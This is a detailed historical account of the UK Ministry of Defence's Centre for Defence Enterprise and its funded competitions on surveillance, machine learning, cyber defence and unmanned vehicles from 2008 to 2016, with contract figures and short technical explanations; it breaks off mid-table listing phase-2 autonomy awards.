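# UK Centre for Defence Enterprise competitions on autonomy, unmanned systems and machine learning, 2008 to 2016

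## What the Centre for Defence Enterprise was and how it chose projects

The Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) was a small office in the UK Ministry of Defence that paid firms and universities to try out new ideas. It opened in May 2008 at Harwell in Oxfordshire and ran until December 2016, when the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) replaced it. CDE was part of the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and had 11 staff around 2015, according to its *About us* page. It did no research of its own. Teams elsewhere in the ministry brought it their problems, and CDE published these as calls for proposals, ran the competitions and placed the contracts, most of them for less than £100,000. The subjects ranged from titanium armour to knitted sleeves for prosthetic limbs. Some calls concerned unmanned vehicles, the automatic analysis of images and data, and early machine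 learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

### Why the ministry opened it

By 2008 the ministry was worried that some engineers saw it as "an impenetrable organisation not open to new businesses", in the words of The Engineer's *Force for the good*. CDE was the idea of Paul Drayson, an engineer and entrepreneur who had served as minister for defence equipment. Luff (2012), who later held a similar post, explained Drayson's reasoning in *Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) showcase*: the armed forces needed new technology, but the people who had it often did not know their work could be useful to defence, so the ministry would have to go and find them.

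Before opening the Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE), the Ministry of Defence had tried two open schemes. The Competition of Ideas, a website launched in October 2006 to collect proposals, drew over 450 and led to 66 funded projects. The Grand Challenge asked British teams to build an autonomous vehicle that could detect military threats in a town. The ministry's opening press release, *Centre for Defence Enterprise* (2008), described CDE as building on both schemes, while Science Business' *Development opportunity* described it as an expansion of the Competition of Ideas.

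The ministry's account of CDE's purpose shifted a little over time. At the launch, the aim was to turn ideas into solutions for quick use on the front line. In 2012, Luff listed the founding aims as making the ministry's needs visible, supporting new supply networks and, "above all", widening the supplier base. By those aims, a contract with a firm new to defence was a partial success even if nothing from it reached a soldier.

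### From call to contract

CDE received proposals through two routes. The enduring competition, at first called the "open call", took ideas on a wide range of defence problems all year round. Each themed competition had a set subject, its own budget and a closing date. CDE started themed competitions in its second year and had held 59 by December 2012, according to Cavanagh's slides, *Centre for Defence Enterprise* (2012). In August 2014 the enduring competition had £3 million a year and each themed competition had around £500,000, according to Cambridge Wireless' *CDE funds research into novel, high-risk, innovations* (2014).

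A firm answering a themed call usually began at a launch event, where ministry staff explained the problem. It could also book a one-to-one session with CDE to discuss an idea. It then registered and submitted its proposal on a web portal. CDE could reject a proposal before any expert assessed it, for instance because it was too long, lacked scientific evidence, promised no meaningful deliverables or repeated a failed bid without obvious changes.

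The remaining bids went to assessors from Dstl, the ministry and sometimes other parts of government. They ranged from technical specialists to front-line military personnel, as CDE's head, Jonathan Byrne, told the interviewer Mark Brierley in about 2012. Assessors scored each bid from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (outstanding) under a scheme called the Performance Assessment Framework. The Centre for Defence Enterprise, in *CDE: how your proposal is assessed*, gave bidders the five criteria:

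- impact on defence and security
- likelihood of exploitation, meaning the chance that the idea could become a mature, usable product
- advancement of important science and technology
- innovation and scientific quality
- technical challenge

The exploitation and technical challenge criteria were hard to satisfy together, because a bid with a short, cheap path to a product would seldom also contain the "very ambitious" science that CDE wanted under technical challenge.

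According to a flowchart of the Centre for Defence Enterprise's (CDE's) internal procedure, one assessor then acted as mentor, drew the scores and comments together and recommended funding the bid or turning it down. CDE circulated its intended decisions inside the ministry. For the enduring competition, the recipients included people who might later pay to develop the idea, such as managers of research programmes and staff of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's purchasing arm. They could open the proposal and challenge the recommendation with evidence before a "decision conference" settled the outcome.

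Each winner received a contract and a technical partner, a government specialist, normally from Dstl, who followed the work. Assessors could volunteer for this role while scoring bids. The partner filed the supplier's bimonthly reports with a summary and the final report with recommendations. Losing bidders received their scores and written feedback. The promised turnaround grew longer over the years. In 2008 CDE's first head, Helen Almey, spoke of feedback within a couple of weeks. Luff gave about 25 days in March 2012, and by that December Cavanagh's slides gave a target of four to six weeks.

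The terms were generous to small suppliers. CDE paid the full cost of a project at a firm price, meaning a sum fixed in advance, so the supplier did not have to find matching funds. The supplier also kept the intellectual property. The details of this arrangement are now hard to check because the government has removed the contents of the page that set them out, *CDE: terms and conditions and contract guidance*.

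The Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), a UK scheme under which public bodies pay firms to develop new technology, also works on the principle of full payment. CDE aligned itself with SBRI but kept its own portal, assessment process and contract terms. SBRI already gave CDE up to £1.5 million a year for phase 1, the short proof-of-concept contracts. In March 2012 Luff announced up to £2 million a year more for phase 2, the larger contracts that some phase 1 winners went on to receive.

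Even a good phase-1 result was far from a usable system. Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (system proven in use). Proof of concept is at about level 3. CDE funded only novel research and sent anyone with a finished product to a different office.

### How much it funded

The Ministry of Defence and CDE occasionally released running totals. In January 2010 the ministry announced the 1,000th proposal. The next month, *The Appliance of Science to Benefit Frontline Troops* (Ministry of Defence, 2010) put the value of contracts so far at £8 million. CDE released the fullest count in February 2015.

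| Date | Proposals received | Funded | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2010 | 1,000 | over 150 | £8 million | Ministry of Defence |
| March 2012 | over 3,000 | 500 contracts | over £23.5 million | Luff |
| December 2012 | over 4,100 | 17% of "viable" proposals | over £36 million | Cavanagh |
| February 2015 | 5,508 | 907 at phase 1 | £55.7 million | Centre for Defence Enterprise |

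The average phase-1 contract was worth about £61,000, and CDE funded about 16% of proposals, based on the 2015 figures. The true success rate was probably slightly higher, since some recent bids would still have been waiting for a decision. Cavanagh's 17% excludes proposals that CDE did not consider viable, so it is not quite the same measure.

By February 2015, about 70% of the contracts had gone to academia and to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Within that group, funding had shifted from SMEs towards universities. According to Cavanagh's slides, SMEs received 52% of the money in 2008-09 but 35% in the first quarter of 2012-13, while the universities' share rose from 11% to 34%. The share going to other suppliers, mainly larger companies, fell from 37% to 31%. Themed calls may account for part of the universities' rise, since academics won 27% of the contracts from themed calls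 and 15% of those from the open call.

### Calls before September 2011

Very little survives about CDE's early themed calls on unmanned vehicles or automated analysis. One clear example is a December 2010 call on combining intelligence from many sources, which the University of Lincoln circulated to its researchers in *Call for Proposals* (2010). CDE expected to fund several studies of about three months each. Among other things, it wanted ways to analyse how networks form and change by combining data on relationships, places and times, and to make predictions from the results. The call closed on 25 January 2011. No budget or list of winners has been found.

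In a call that closed on 15 September 2010, reported in Eureka's *Novel underwater sensing*, the ministry asked for "novel" automatic target recognition in sonar images, meaning software that picks out objects of interest in pictures made from sound. It also asked for better sensors and signal processing for protecting forces at sea, and told bidders not to bring back signal processing "that has been tried and failed before". The notice resembles a CDE themed call, with a seminar and an invitation to suppliers from outside the field, but it does not mention CDE, and there is again no trace of a budget or winners.

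At an exhibition in February 2010, the Ministry of Defence showed work by Athene Works, a Leeds firm with £44,000 from the CDE to research buoyancy propulsion for Little Owl, an unmanned aircraft that might stay up for as long as three months. Waterfall Solutions had £70,000 for three projects on 3D surveillance, and 2D3 had £35,000 for a wide-area camera system. The ministry's *Innovation on show from the Centre for Defence Enterprise* (2012) reported that by March 2012 2d3 Sensing had won four CDE contracts worth £240,000 in all and was combining GPS with vision-based tracking to locate hostile forces from the air. 2d3 Sensing was apparently the same business as 2D3. It is not known whether any of these awards came from a themed call or the open call.

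It is unclear whether CDE funded any of a batch of ministry contracts from February 2009. Defense Daily reported about $162,000 for Swarm Systems to develop a cooperating swarm of very small unmanned aircraft, about $39,500 for Mindsheet to toughen its ground robot Testudo, and about $1.8 million for Team Stellar, the winner of the Grand Challenge. The batch also included a helmet lining made of D3O, a shock-absorbing material. The ministry later counted a £96,000 award for such a lining as CDE funding, which roughly matches the sum in the batch at the exchange rate of the time. The batch may therefore have contained some CDE contracts, but no evidence links the swarm or the robots to CDE.

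### What the contract lists contain

In his 2012 speech, Luff promised that details of awards would be on CDE's website from that autumn. CDE published them in February 2015, and they went back only to April 2012. The lists group contracts by competition and by the financial year in which CDE placed them. Each entry gives the supplier, supplier type, reference number, project title and contract value. The lists omit start dates, results and losing bids.

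The earliest list, the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *CDE funded contracts* for 2012-13, has 82 contracts under 11 headings. They total about £5.0 million, or an average of £61,000 each, the same average as in the overall totals. All the contracts of £100,000 or more are under one heading, "Innovation in ISTAR". ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which means collecting and using information about a battlefield.

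That list is almost certainly an incomplete record of the year's spending. Byrne had told Brierley that CDE expected to handle over £10 million a year. Although the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *CDE funded contracts* for 2013-14 includes awards from the open call, which had a budget of about £2.5 million, this list omits them. It also has no heading for a June 2012 competition on unmanned systems at sea, which Unmanned Systems Technology's *New MOD Development Programme for Unmanned Maritime Systems Technology* (2012) advertised. CDE may have awarded those contracts in another year or under another name, or awarded none.

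The titles can be uninformative too. Three firms won money in the "Cyber situational awareness" competition for projects all called "Cyber Situational awareness". One reference number is also listed for two unrelated projects from two companies. CDE once held fuller records, but according to its *CDE: intellectual property* (2015), it deleted most of each submission about six months after a competition ended, to protect the bidder's ideas. It kept a summary of every proposal indefinitely, but for funded projects it released only the title, price, supplier and names of deliverables. The 2012-13 list omits the deliverables.

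### What it meant for a project to move on

When ministers or firms said a CDE project had progressed, they could mean that it had won a further contract, gained a place in a research programme or delivered equipment to a user.

A phase-2 contract shows that assessors thought the first results worth more money, but it still funds research. The Welsh company ITSUS, for example, received £50,000 from CDE and then another £104,000 to study how military networks could make better use of scarce bandwidth.

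Adoption by a Dstl programme is stronger evidence, because a team with its own budget and problem to solve has chosen to continue the idea. For example, Cavanagh's slides describe a project to modify keratin fibres that started with open-call money, after a chance discussion between a Dstl scientist and a textiles researcher, and then received a phase-2 contract from the programme on chemical, biological and radiological defence. DE&S could also take up an idea. Intelligent Textiles, which weaves fabrics that carry power and data, received £234,000 from CDE over three stages and then won a DE&S technology demonstrator programme, though a demonstrator is not yet equipment that soldiers carry.

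Equipment is in service when people use it in their work. CDE's favourite example was an exercise bike for troops with leg injuries. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash built the original with £50,000 from CDE and an improved version with £80,000 from Dstl, and by 2012 patients at the Headley Court rehabilitation centre were using it regularly.

Brierley asked Byrne what proportion of projects got beyond proof of concept and into use with the armed forces. Byrne said that about 17% of proposals won funding, that some high-risk ideas naturally failed, and that "knowing what doesn't work is still useful". He did not say what proportion of projects entered use.

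## Image analysis, machine learning and the first unmanned vehicle calls, 2011 to early 2015

Between September 2011 and June 2014, CDE ran four linked competitions on ISTAR (battlefield intelligence and surveillance). They served a ministry project called ISTAR Concepts and Solutions, later renamed C4ISR Concepts and Solutions, which studied the systems the armed forces might need 3 to 30 years ahead. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Information processing and sensemaking* (2014), the last call document in the series, gives the dates and subjects of all four.

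| Date | Subject | Awards traced |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Novel integrated ISTAR solutions | None; they probably predate the published lists |
| February 2012 | ISTAR support to urban operations | Probably 7, worth £839,881 |
| February 2013 | Generic enablers for ISTAR with low size, weight, power and cost | 5, worth £381,850 |
| June 2014 | Information processing and sensemaking | Probably 2, one of them worth £69,116 |

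CDE's awards were a small part of the project's spending. QinetiQ, a large defence research company, had a £6.4 million contract to lead the project's "Engine Room" alongside Dstl, other firms and universities, according to Airforce Technology.

### Video, faces and 3D models

The Centre for Defence Enterprise lists seven contracts from 2012-13 under "Innovation in ISTAR" without dating the call. The call was probably the February 2012 one, because the title of a project by the small firm Createc includes a misspelt "support to urban operations". The awards averaged about £120,000, twice the usual size of a phase-1 contract.

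The largest contract, £171,000, went to the University of Warwick for a warning system that would recognise people's actions and predict their activity. BAE Systems received £154,000 to demonstrate algorithms for distributed tracking, and Roke Manor Research received £131,000 for automatic 3D reconstruction "from the ground, air and inside buildings". The University of York received £119,000 for processing faces in large volumes of poor-quality data. The other three contracts went to Thales for passive sonar, Plextek for detecting new radar threats and Createc for a project called Digital Scrim.

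Some titles are specific enough to show what the software had to compute. Warwick's system had to label a person's action from changes in their image across video frames, then estimate which activity the action belonged to before that activity was complete. An earlier warning leaves more time to respond but is based on fewer frames, so it is more likely to be wrong.

Distributed tracking means following an object with several sensors that share their estimates. Suppose two sensors put a vehicle at positions x₁ and x₂, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise sensor:

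x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Two sensors that are each accurate to about 10 metres would together be accurate to about 7. But sensors on a network pass reports to one another, so two estimates may rest partly on the same observation. Combining them then counts that observation twice, and the system underestimates its error. A distributed tracker has to prevent this without sending every raw measurement to one central computer.

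The February 2013 call was about making such equipment small and cheap enough to carry. Lancaster University won £79,700 for software to analyse video on board in real time. A small aircraft that can do this does not have to transmit all its footage, which saves power and radio capacity. Roke Manor Research received £76,454 to cut the power used by unmanned aircraft on "perch and stare" missions, in which the aircraft lands and watches instead of circling. According to the Centre for Defence Enterprise, the other winners were Heriot-Watt University (miniature antennas), Thales (a portable lookout aid for soldiers) and the University of Bristol.

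Bristol's £75,333 project was on video super-resolution, which produces a sharp image from several coarse ones. The camera moves slightly between frames, so the pixels of each frame fall on slightly different points in the scene. The software estimates these shifts to a fraction of a pixel, then searches for the finer image that would best reproduce all the frames if it were shifted, blurred and coarsened in the same way. This takes a lot of repetitive arithmetic, which a purpose-built circuit can do on less power than a general processor, so Bristol proposed "hardware accelerated" processing. The technique appealed to the military because a cheap, low-power camera might then do the job of a better one.

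CDE also funded software to sort text and other data. A 2013-14 competition on countering terrorist networks led to seven contracts worth a total of £428,381. Jane Technologies proposed ranking material by how urgently it needed translation, Montvieux proposed sorting social media posts, and BAE Systems proposed looking for anomalies in people's movements. These projects addressed parts of a problem that the fourth ISTAR call described in full.

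### The 2014 call for machine learning

CDE opened "Information processing and sensemaking" with an event in London on 22 May 2014 and closed it on 26 June. It offered £600,000 for projects of up to a year, with up to £1 million more for phase 2. CDE expected most bids to cost between £50,000 and £100,000, so the £600,000 would have paid for about 6 to 12 projects.

The call document began by describing how analysts' work had changed. Traditional intelligence work starts from a target. If the task is to detect enemy vehicles crossing a border, the ministry knows what the vehicles look like, how much heat they give off and where to watch, so it can choose a suitable sensor, collect only the images it needs and have people examine them. A peace support operation may have no obvious target, and people's opinions and intentions can matter as much as the location of vehicles. The evidence might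 include aerial images, intercepted signals, written reports and conversations with local civilians, each with its own delays and errors. CDE expected the number of sources to keep growing while analysts and commanders could examine about as many as before.

CDE asked for help with six problems:

- associating structured data, such as databases, with unstructured data, such as written reports
- tracking how errors and uncertainty carry through when different kinds of data are combined
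- generating hypotheses that analysts could test against the evidence
- learning complex relationships from varied data
- building models that would offer analysts alternative interpretations
- handling data on a large scale

In the fourth, CDE explicitly asked for machine learning to find patterns and bring them to an analyst's attention. Its examples of promising approaches included "deep learning techniques like Google's word2vec". Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units arranged in layers. It stacks many layers so that later ones can build on patterns found by earlier ones.

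Word2vec turns each word into a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A small neural network processes a large body of text and adjusts the vectors until it can use a word's vector to predict the words that tend to appear near it, or use the nearby words to predict the word. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "lorry" and "truck", end up with similar vectors. An intelligence analyst could use this to find reports that describe the same thing in different terms, without anyone writing a list of synonyms. CDE was using the term "deep learning" loosely, since word2vec has only one hidden layer.

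CDE also suggested approaches that had little to do with neural networks, including alerting methods from finance, lessons from the Netflix Prize (a public contest to improve film recommendations) and probabilistic graphical models. These models represent uncertain facts as a network of variables and calculate how evidence about one should change belief in the others. CDE was particularly interested in mature academic methods that analysts were not yet using.

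The terms were closer to those of a software project than to those of the usual proof-of-concept study. Bidders had to deliver source code by August 2015 for an experiment that September, and CDE ruled out projects whose main output was a literature review. Dstl planned to provide a licence for an existing analysis toolkit and a large data set from the VAST 2014 Challenge, a visual analysis contest. A second notice from CDE, *CDE themed competition*, required prototypes to run at "near-operational speeds". The most successful could continue in the C4ISR project or move to a test environment where real users would try them on real data.

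The awards are much harder to trace than the call. The Centre for Defence Enterprise announced a contract list for 2014-15 along with the earlier lists, but no copy has been found. The evidence on winners therefore comes from individual procurement notices.

One notice, from Contracts Finder (2015), the government's procurement website, records £69,116 for the University of Liverpool in November 2014. The project was to use "particle flow" to handle uncertainty in "future problem-based information processing", which closely matches the wording of the call. Particle methods represent uncertainty as a cloud of possible answers. When new evidence arrives, many of these methods change the weight given to each answer, while particle flow moves the whole cloud towards the answers that fit. This helps in complicated problems, where few of the original guesses may be close to the truth. Another notice,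 copied on the procurement site Stotles as *CDE36529*, is for "Qualitative Domain model based Sensemaking" and gives no supplier or value. Neither notice names the competition, but the titles and dates make the link likely.

### Insider threats and automated cyber defence

CDE funded deep learning before it named the technique in the sensemaking call. In 2013-14 it held a competition on "host-based" detection of insider threats, meaning software on individual computers that would detect when someone misused legitimate access. CDE lists 11 winners, who shared £977,769.

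Cubica Technology received £44,125, the second-smallest of the 11 awards, to apply deep learning to several kinds of activity on a computer at once. No other project title in the lists for 2012-13 and 2013-14 mentions deep learning. Durham University won £134,818 for "Ben-ware", software to identify unusual human behaviour across different kinds of computer system. RipJar won £136,125 to detect anomalies in real time from metadata and unstructured content.

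Most of these titles imply the same basic method of learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. The main obstacle is that malicious insiders are rare. If one employee in 10,000 is a threat and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 100 innocent people for every guilty one it catches. Combining several kinds of evidence, as Cubica proposed, can reduce these errors. The titles do not show how well any of the 11 systems did this.

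The next cyber competition was about how to respond to a detected attack. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Automating cyber defence responses* (2014) divided the work into four steps: collecting data, identifying the attack, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. CDE wanted proposals only for the third step and told bidders to assume that systems for the others already existed. The press release, Dstl's *Cyber defence funding worth £2 million available to suppliers* (2014), gives a budget of £1 million for each of two phases, so phase 1 alone had about twice the budget of an ordinary themed competition.

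A winning tool might respond to an attack by changing a firewall's settings, isolating part of a network, restricting access or warning staff. Each response could also harm the defender. For example, disconnecting a network may stop a military operation that depends on it. CDE therefore required a set of measurements for every possible course of action, such as the level of risk and the effect on the mission. The tool would use them to rank the options and help decide whether a machine or a person should act. It also had to show how it had reached its choice and let users return to human decision-making.

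Dstl would not supply data for this competition, so bidders had to find their own. Testing on borrowed or invented data is a weakness because the call described military networks as having "unique threats". Successful tools might still have become part of a shared framework that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US were building to test automated responses.

The competition closed on 23 October 2014, and CDE expected to start placing contracts in December. On 17 December it awarded £55,590 to Insighlytics for a system "to identify the best response", according to Contracts Finder (2016). The date and title fit this competition, but again the notice does not name it.

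Cyberlytic was probably another winner. *Improving responses to cyber-attacks* (2015), a Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) case study, reports that the company won a CDE contract at about this time to research "an appropriate, context-driven automated response" to attacks. Its chief executive, Stuart Laidlaw, said that completing two CDE projects in 2013 had given the founders the confidence to start the business. Cyberlytic used the research to develop the Cyber Threat Profiler, which assessed the risk of attacks in real time using machine learning and adaptive rules. By 2015 the company had funding from a UK venture capital investor. The case study is good evidence that CDE helped to create a company and a product, but it names no military user.

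RJD Technology had used Dstl money to develop a tool that assessed how cyber attacks affect a mission. With CDE funding, it added machine learning so that the tool could choose a response. By August 2016 it had demonstrated the principle and was looking to build a full prototype, according to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Dynamic cyber situational awareness tool* (2016). That account does not identify the competition that funded the work.

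### Unmanned vessels and defence at sea

CDE's first clearly documented competition on unmanned vehicles opened in Bristol on 26 June 2012 and closed on 9 August. The ministry was preparing a programme on unmanned systems at sea and presented the competition as a way for new suppliers to enter it. Unmanned Systems Technology reported that the ministry wanted vessels that could stay out longer, interpret their immediate surroundings and make better use of limited communications. The ministry also asked for ways to relay messages between underwater, surface and air vehicles, and to recover surface and air vehicles after long missions.

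The maritime competition is missing from both the 2012-13 and 2013-14 contract lists, but one of its bids may appear under another heading. In May 2013 the University of Southampton received £88,376 for "self-powered autonomous surface & underwater vehicles for persistent observation". The Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) lists this project under the enduring competition, but its reference number, CDE28875, is much lower than those of most awards made that spring. Contracts from the February 2012 ISTAR call are numbered around 26,000 to 27,000, and those from the February 2013 call are above 31,000. If CDE numbered proposals roughly in order, Southampton's dates from about the middle of 2012, when the maritime competition was open. CDE could have moved a good bid to the enduring competition, or the timing could be a coincidence.

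Blue Bear Systems Research, which later won a contract in CDE's drone swarm competition, received £87,226 in 2012-13 for a low-cost unmanned surface vessel. The vessel was to shadow and "auto interdict" other craft, which suggests intercepting them with little or no human steering. The money came from a competition on the security of maritime operations, in which only one of the five winning projects' titles mentions an unmanned vehicle.

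The clearest case of a CDE maritime project leading to further work was a QinetiQ study of warship defence, though it involved no unmanned vessel. QinetiQ used CDE money to study how a warship could defend itself against small, fast boats by combining information from its existing sensors and coordinating its close-range weapons. MarineLink's *Small Boat Counter-offensive Contract for QinetiQ* (8 April 2013) reported that Dstl then gave the company a further contract to research the coordinated defence of the fleet. Philip Smith of Dstl said it chose QinetiQ partly for its earlier proposed solution and partly for its experience in maritime command systems. The CDE results therefore helped to win the contract, though QinetiQ's size and long record were also advantages. None of QinetiQ's titles in the 2012-13 list matches the work, so CDE probably placed the original contract before April 2012.

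C-Enduro and AutoNaut, two better-known vessels of the period, came from a different scheme. AutoNaut ran on wave power, while C-Enduro gathered energy from its surroundings and had a small backup diesel generator. Both were meant to collect ocean data for months at a time. Their makers, ASV and MOST (AV), were chosen from five phase-1 winners in a Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI) competition, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2013). The Technology Strategy Board, the UK's innovation agency, and the Natural Environment Research Council funded the competition, and Dstl paid for some additional elements. The two schemes are easy to confuse because CDE's 2012 maritime call also carried the SBRI name.

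By 2014, much larger sums for maritime autonomy were available outside CDE. Dstl's *£9 million available for future of Maritime Autonomous Systems* announced four initiatives that July, each with different partners. The largest offered £5 million over three years for projects worth £500,000 to £1.5 million, so a single project could cost as much as three typical CDE themed competitions. Another set aside £1.5 million for technology that unmanned systems could use in any environment.

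### Ground vehicles built to survive explosions

CDE's competition on unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), launched in January 2015, excluded work on autonomy. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Highly robust ground platforms* (2014) ruled out funding for "algorithms for autonomy, artificial intelligence or control". A person would drive the vehicle remotely, and the research would focus on keeping it working after an explosion.

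The ministry had become good at protecting the people inside vehicles, but a blast that left them unhurt could still wreck the vehicle. Without passengers, "the most fragile component", engineers could design for toughness from the beginning. CDE suggested, for example, that small devices generally survive blasts better than large ones, and that plain bearings tend to be tougher than ball bearings. Bidders could develop a single component or build a complete vehicle that weighed no more than 50 kg and had a camera that sent pictures to its operator.

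Dstl planned to test each complete vehicle by exploding buried charges of increasing size while the vehicle was running, and to judge it by how much of it still worked. This was an unusually clear test for a CDE competition, because every vehicle would face the same threat and a failure would be hard to explain away.

The Centre for Defence Enterprise awarded six contracts worth a total of £473,277, nearly all of the £500,000 available. The largest, at £93,289, went to the University of Sheffield for its Modular Explosive Resistant Vehicle. David Barrett, a sole trader, received £85,878 for a project called Hedgehog, and BAE Systems received £75,844 for a design inspired by biology. Plextek's £75,200 project used a "highly redundant modular architecture", meaning the vehicle can lose some parts and keep working. Autonomous Devices received £78,064 for "collective actuation", which may have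 applied a similar idea to the moving parts, and J C Engineering Solutions received £65,002 for a suspension system.

The winners had until January 2016 to finish. Dstl hoped to follow this work by spending up to £500,000 to develop either the best vehicle or a new one combining the best features of several. The contract list for 2015-16 contains no phase-2 award for this work.

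## The autonomy and big data competition, 2015 to 2017

CDE excluded autonomy from its ground vehicle competition in January 2015, but that September it opened a much larger competition called "Autonomy and big data for defence". It offered at least £4 million over two phases for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate and to help analysts cope with more information than they could read. CDE funded 24 short projects and then six larger ones, two of which won a third round of funding in 2018.

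### The Innovation Challenge

The competition was part of the Defence Growth Partnership Innovation Challenge, a £10 million fund that the Ministry of Defence announced in March 2015. The partnership brought together the government and large British defence companies to compete better abroad. It had just opened the UK Defence Solutions Centre (UKDSC) in Farnborough, whose staff were seconded from the defence industry. UKDSC and Dstl looked for subjects that combined a serious military problem with "attractive future export markets" (Centre for Defence Enterprise, 2015), and CDE ran the competitions.

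UKDSC specialists joined the government's assessors in reading the bids, so small firms were showing their ideas to people who normally worked for much larger companies. The specialists signed a non-disclosure agreement to protect bidders' intellectual property. In return for sharing their ideas, winners had a chance to meet industrial partners who might develop those ideas further.

CDE planned four competitions with up to £2.5 million each, but only three have been traced: one on training, one on persistent surveillance from the air, and one on autonomy and big data. The last covered two subjects and had a bigger budget, so it may have replaced two of the planned competitions.

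The first two led to 23 contracts in September 2015, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Growth Partnership Innovation Challenge winners announced*. Persistent surveillance, which mainly funded sensors, accounted for 11 of them, worth £944,168. Four projects then shared £1.35 million in phase 2, according to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Winners announced for Defence Growth Partnership Innovation Challenge* (2016). They were the University of Birmingham's towed radar, Amethyst Research's infrared camera, Glyndŵr Innovations' lightweight optical system and QinetiQ's laser radar. Software could switch the laser radar during a mission between jobs such as 3D imaging, measuring distance and communication.

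### Four problems with data

The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Competition document* (2015) set four challenges. The first was to find ways for self-driving military vehicles to gather and use map data. Most self-driving systems, especially civilian ones, start with a detailed map and add what their sensors detect on the way. A military vehicle may have only an old map, or none, and an enemy may be jamming GPS. The vehicle may also need to stay hidden, which rules out sensors that give off detectable signals, so CDE preferred passive sensors such as cameras. It did not want new airframes or engines.

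The second challenge was about searching data in remote places. A deployed force has few computers, few people to run them and an unreliable connection home. CDE asked for tools to store, find and display data without a well-connected data centre. It told bidders in all four challenges that a laptop was "at the high end of processing power".

For the third challenge, bidders had to find ways to judge the reliability of sources. Commanders might combine classified reports with social media posts by strangers, so CDE wanted each piece of data to carry tags that would help users judge how far to trust it. CDE also expected a confidence score in the tags to allow later examination "for audit, legal or ethical reasons", especially where the rules on collecting and using data might change during an operation. It mentioned copyright and the protection of personal data as well.

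The fourth challenge was to keep new surveillance systems from overwhelming analysts with data. Software could process the data at the sensor, so that less of it reached the analysts, or sort it after it arrived.

CDE had raised much the same problem in its 2014 machine learning call, for which Dstl planned to supply a large data set. This time Dstl would provide no data sets, equipment or information, so bidders had to find their own. That made it easier to run many projects at once, but two teams working on the same challenge could report good results on different data.

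Phase-1 projects could last up to six months and had to finish by 30 June 2016 at TRL 3 to 4, roughly a laboratory proof of concept. Phase 2 was meant to reach TRL 5 to 6 by combining several phase-1 results into systems that CDE could see working in realistic conditions.

### The phase-1 projects

In January 2016 the Ministry of Defence's *Winners of £2 million autonomy and big data funding announced* named 24 projects, 16 of them with SMEs, and called the competition the largest that the Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) had run. CDE's contract list has only 22 of them, worth £1,883,250 in total, and omits two from the University of Sheffield. Both appeared at a CDE exhibition that September, so they evidently went ahead. If the full £2 million was spent, Sheffield's two contracts were worth about £58,000 each.

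The sources also disagree about two titles. The contract list gives TRW a project on timeline visualisation and Mass Consultants one called "Autonomy & big data for defence". The ministry's announcement assigns the timeline project to Mass and lists a TRW project on mapping with falling cameras. The announcement is almost certainly right, because the Centre for Defence Enterprise later described Mass's work in *Timeline visualisation for provenance-based big data sensemaking* (2016), and the camera project appeared under the name of Conekt, an engineering consultancy in Solihull.

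CDE did not publish which challenge each winner answered, so the grouping below is based on project titles and later descriptions of the work. A few projects could fit in two rows.

| Challenge | Projects | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles without GPS or current maps | 11 | Atlas Elektronik, Createc, Horiba Mira, Oxbotica, Polaris Consulting (two), QinetiQ, Stormcharge, Swarm Systems, TRW, Vectis |
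| Data search in remote places | 2 | Autonomous Devices, University of Sheffield |
| Reliability of sources | 6 | BMT Defence Services, CountingLab, Cubica Technology, Exa Informatics, Mass Consultants, Roke Manor Research |
| Relief for analysts | 5 | Massive Analytic, Polaris Consulting, Selex ES, SimCentric, University of Sheffield |

The vehicle projects received about £958,000, half of the listed total. Unlike most earlier CDE competitions, this one has some published results, because CDE issued short case studies before the exhibition. The case studies are promotional, and few contain numbers.

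QinetiQ tried to build 3D models for navigation from photographs that the public had posted online. Away from famous landmarks, the images were on average 580 times less dense than in the carefully prepared collections that researchers use, according to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Extracting visual navigation data from open-source imagery* (2016). Only 6% of these images included the location where they were taken, against 60% in the prepared collections. A method that works well for famous landmarks may therefore have very little data to use elsewhere.

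Polaris worked on using cameras and radar to find a vessel's position near the coast. Its software adjusted the weight of each source to suit conditions, giving the camera less weight in fog, for example. In simulations of Portsmouth Harbour and the Solent, the average error was about 100 feet (30 metres), according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Firm Develops GPS-Free Positioning System* (2016). That might be accurate enough for open water, but hardly for a narrow channel.

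Perhaps the clearest result among the data projects came from BMT Defence Services. Working with Oxford University and the charity Rescue Global, it asked volunteers to mark floods, damage and tarpaulins on satellite images. As a group, the volunteers did about as well as experts. The system used machine learning to estimate each volunteer's accuracy and bias, and could assign tasks based on those estimates, as the Centre for Defence Enterprise explained in *Learning to trust the crowd* (2016). The test suited disaster relief better than war, where some contributors might try to deceive.

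The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Tools for data compression* (2016) reports that Sheffield compressed databases to less than half the size that standard tools achieved, so that people in the field could carry them on mobile devices. Its original title mentions Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a record of what a collection contains, far smaller than the collection itself, that can be used to check whether an item is definitely absent or probably present. The Centre's *Knowledge based autonomous big data validation* (2016) describes how Exa Informatics put its data-checking software on a portable, low-power box that needed no internet connection.

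Mass came closest to addressing the legal side of the third challenge. Its displays showed how far the data behind a report could be trusted, so that a commander could see when the rules of engagement required more intelligence before a decision.

### Six projects go further

The Centre for Defence Enterprise lists six phase-2 contracts worth £2,504,324, about half a million pounds more than the promised minimum.

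| Company | Phase-1 project | Phase-1 value | Phase-2 project | Phase-2 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxbotica | Experience-based localisation | £80,783 | Off-road navigation with stereo cameras | £548,998 |
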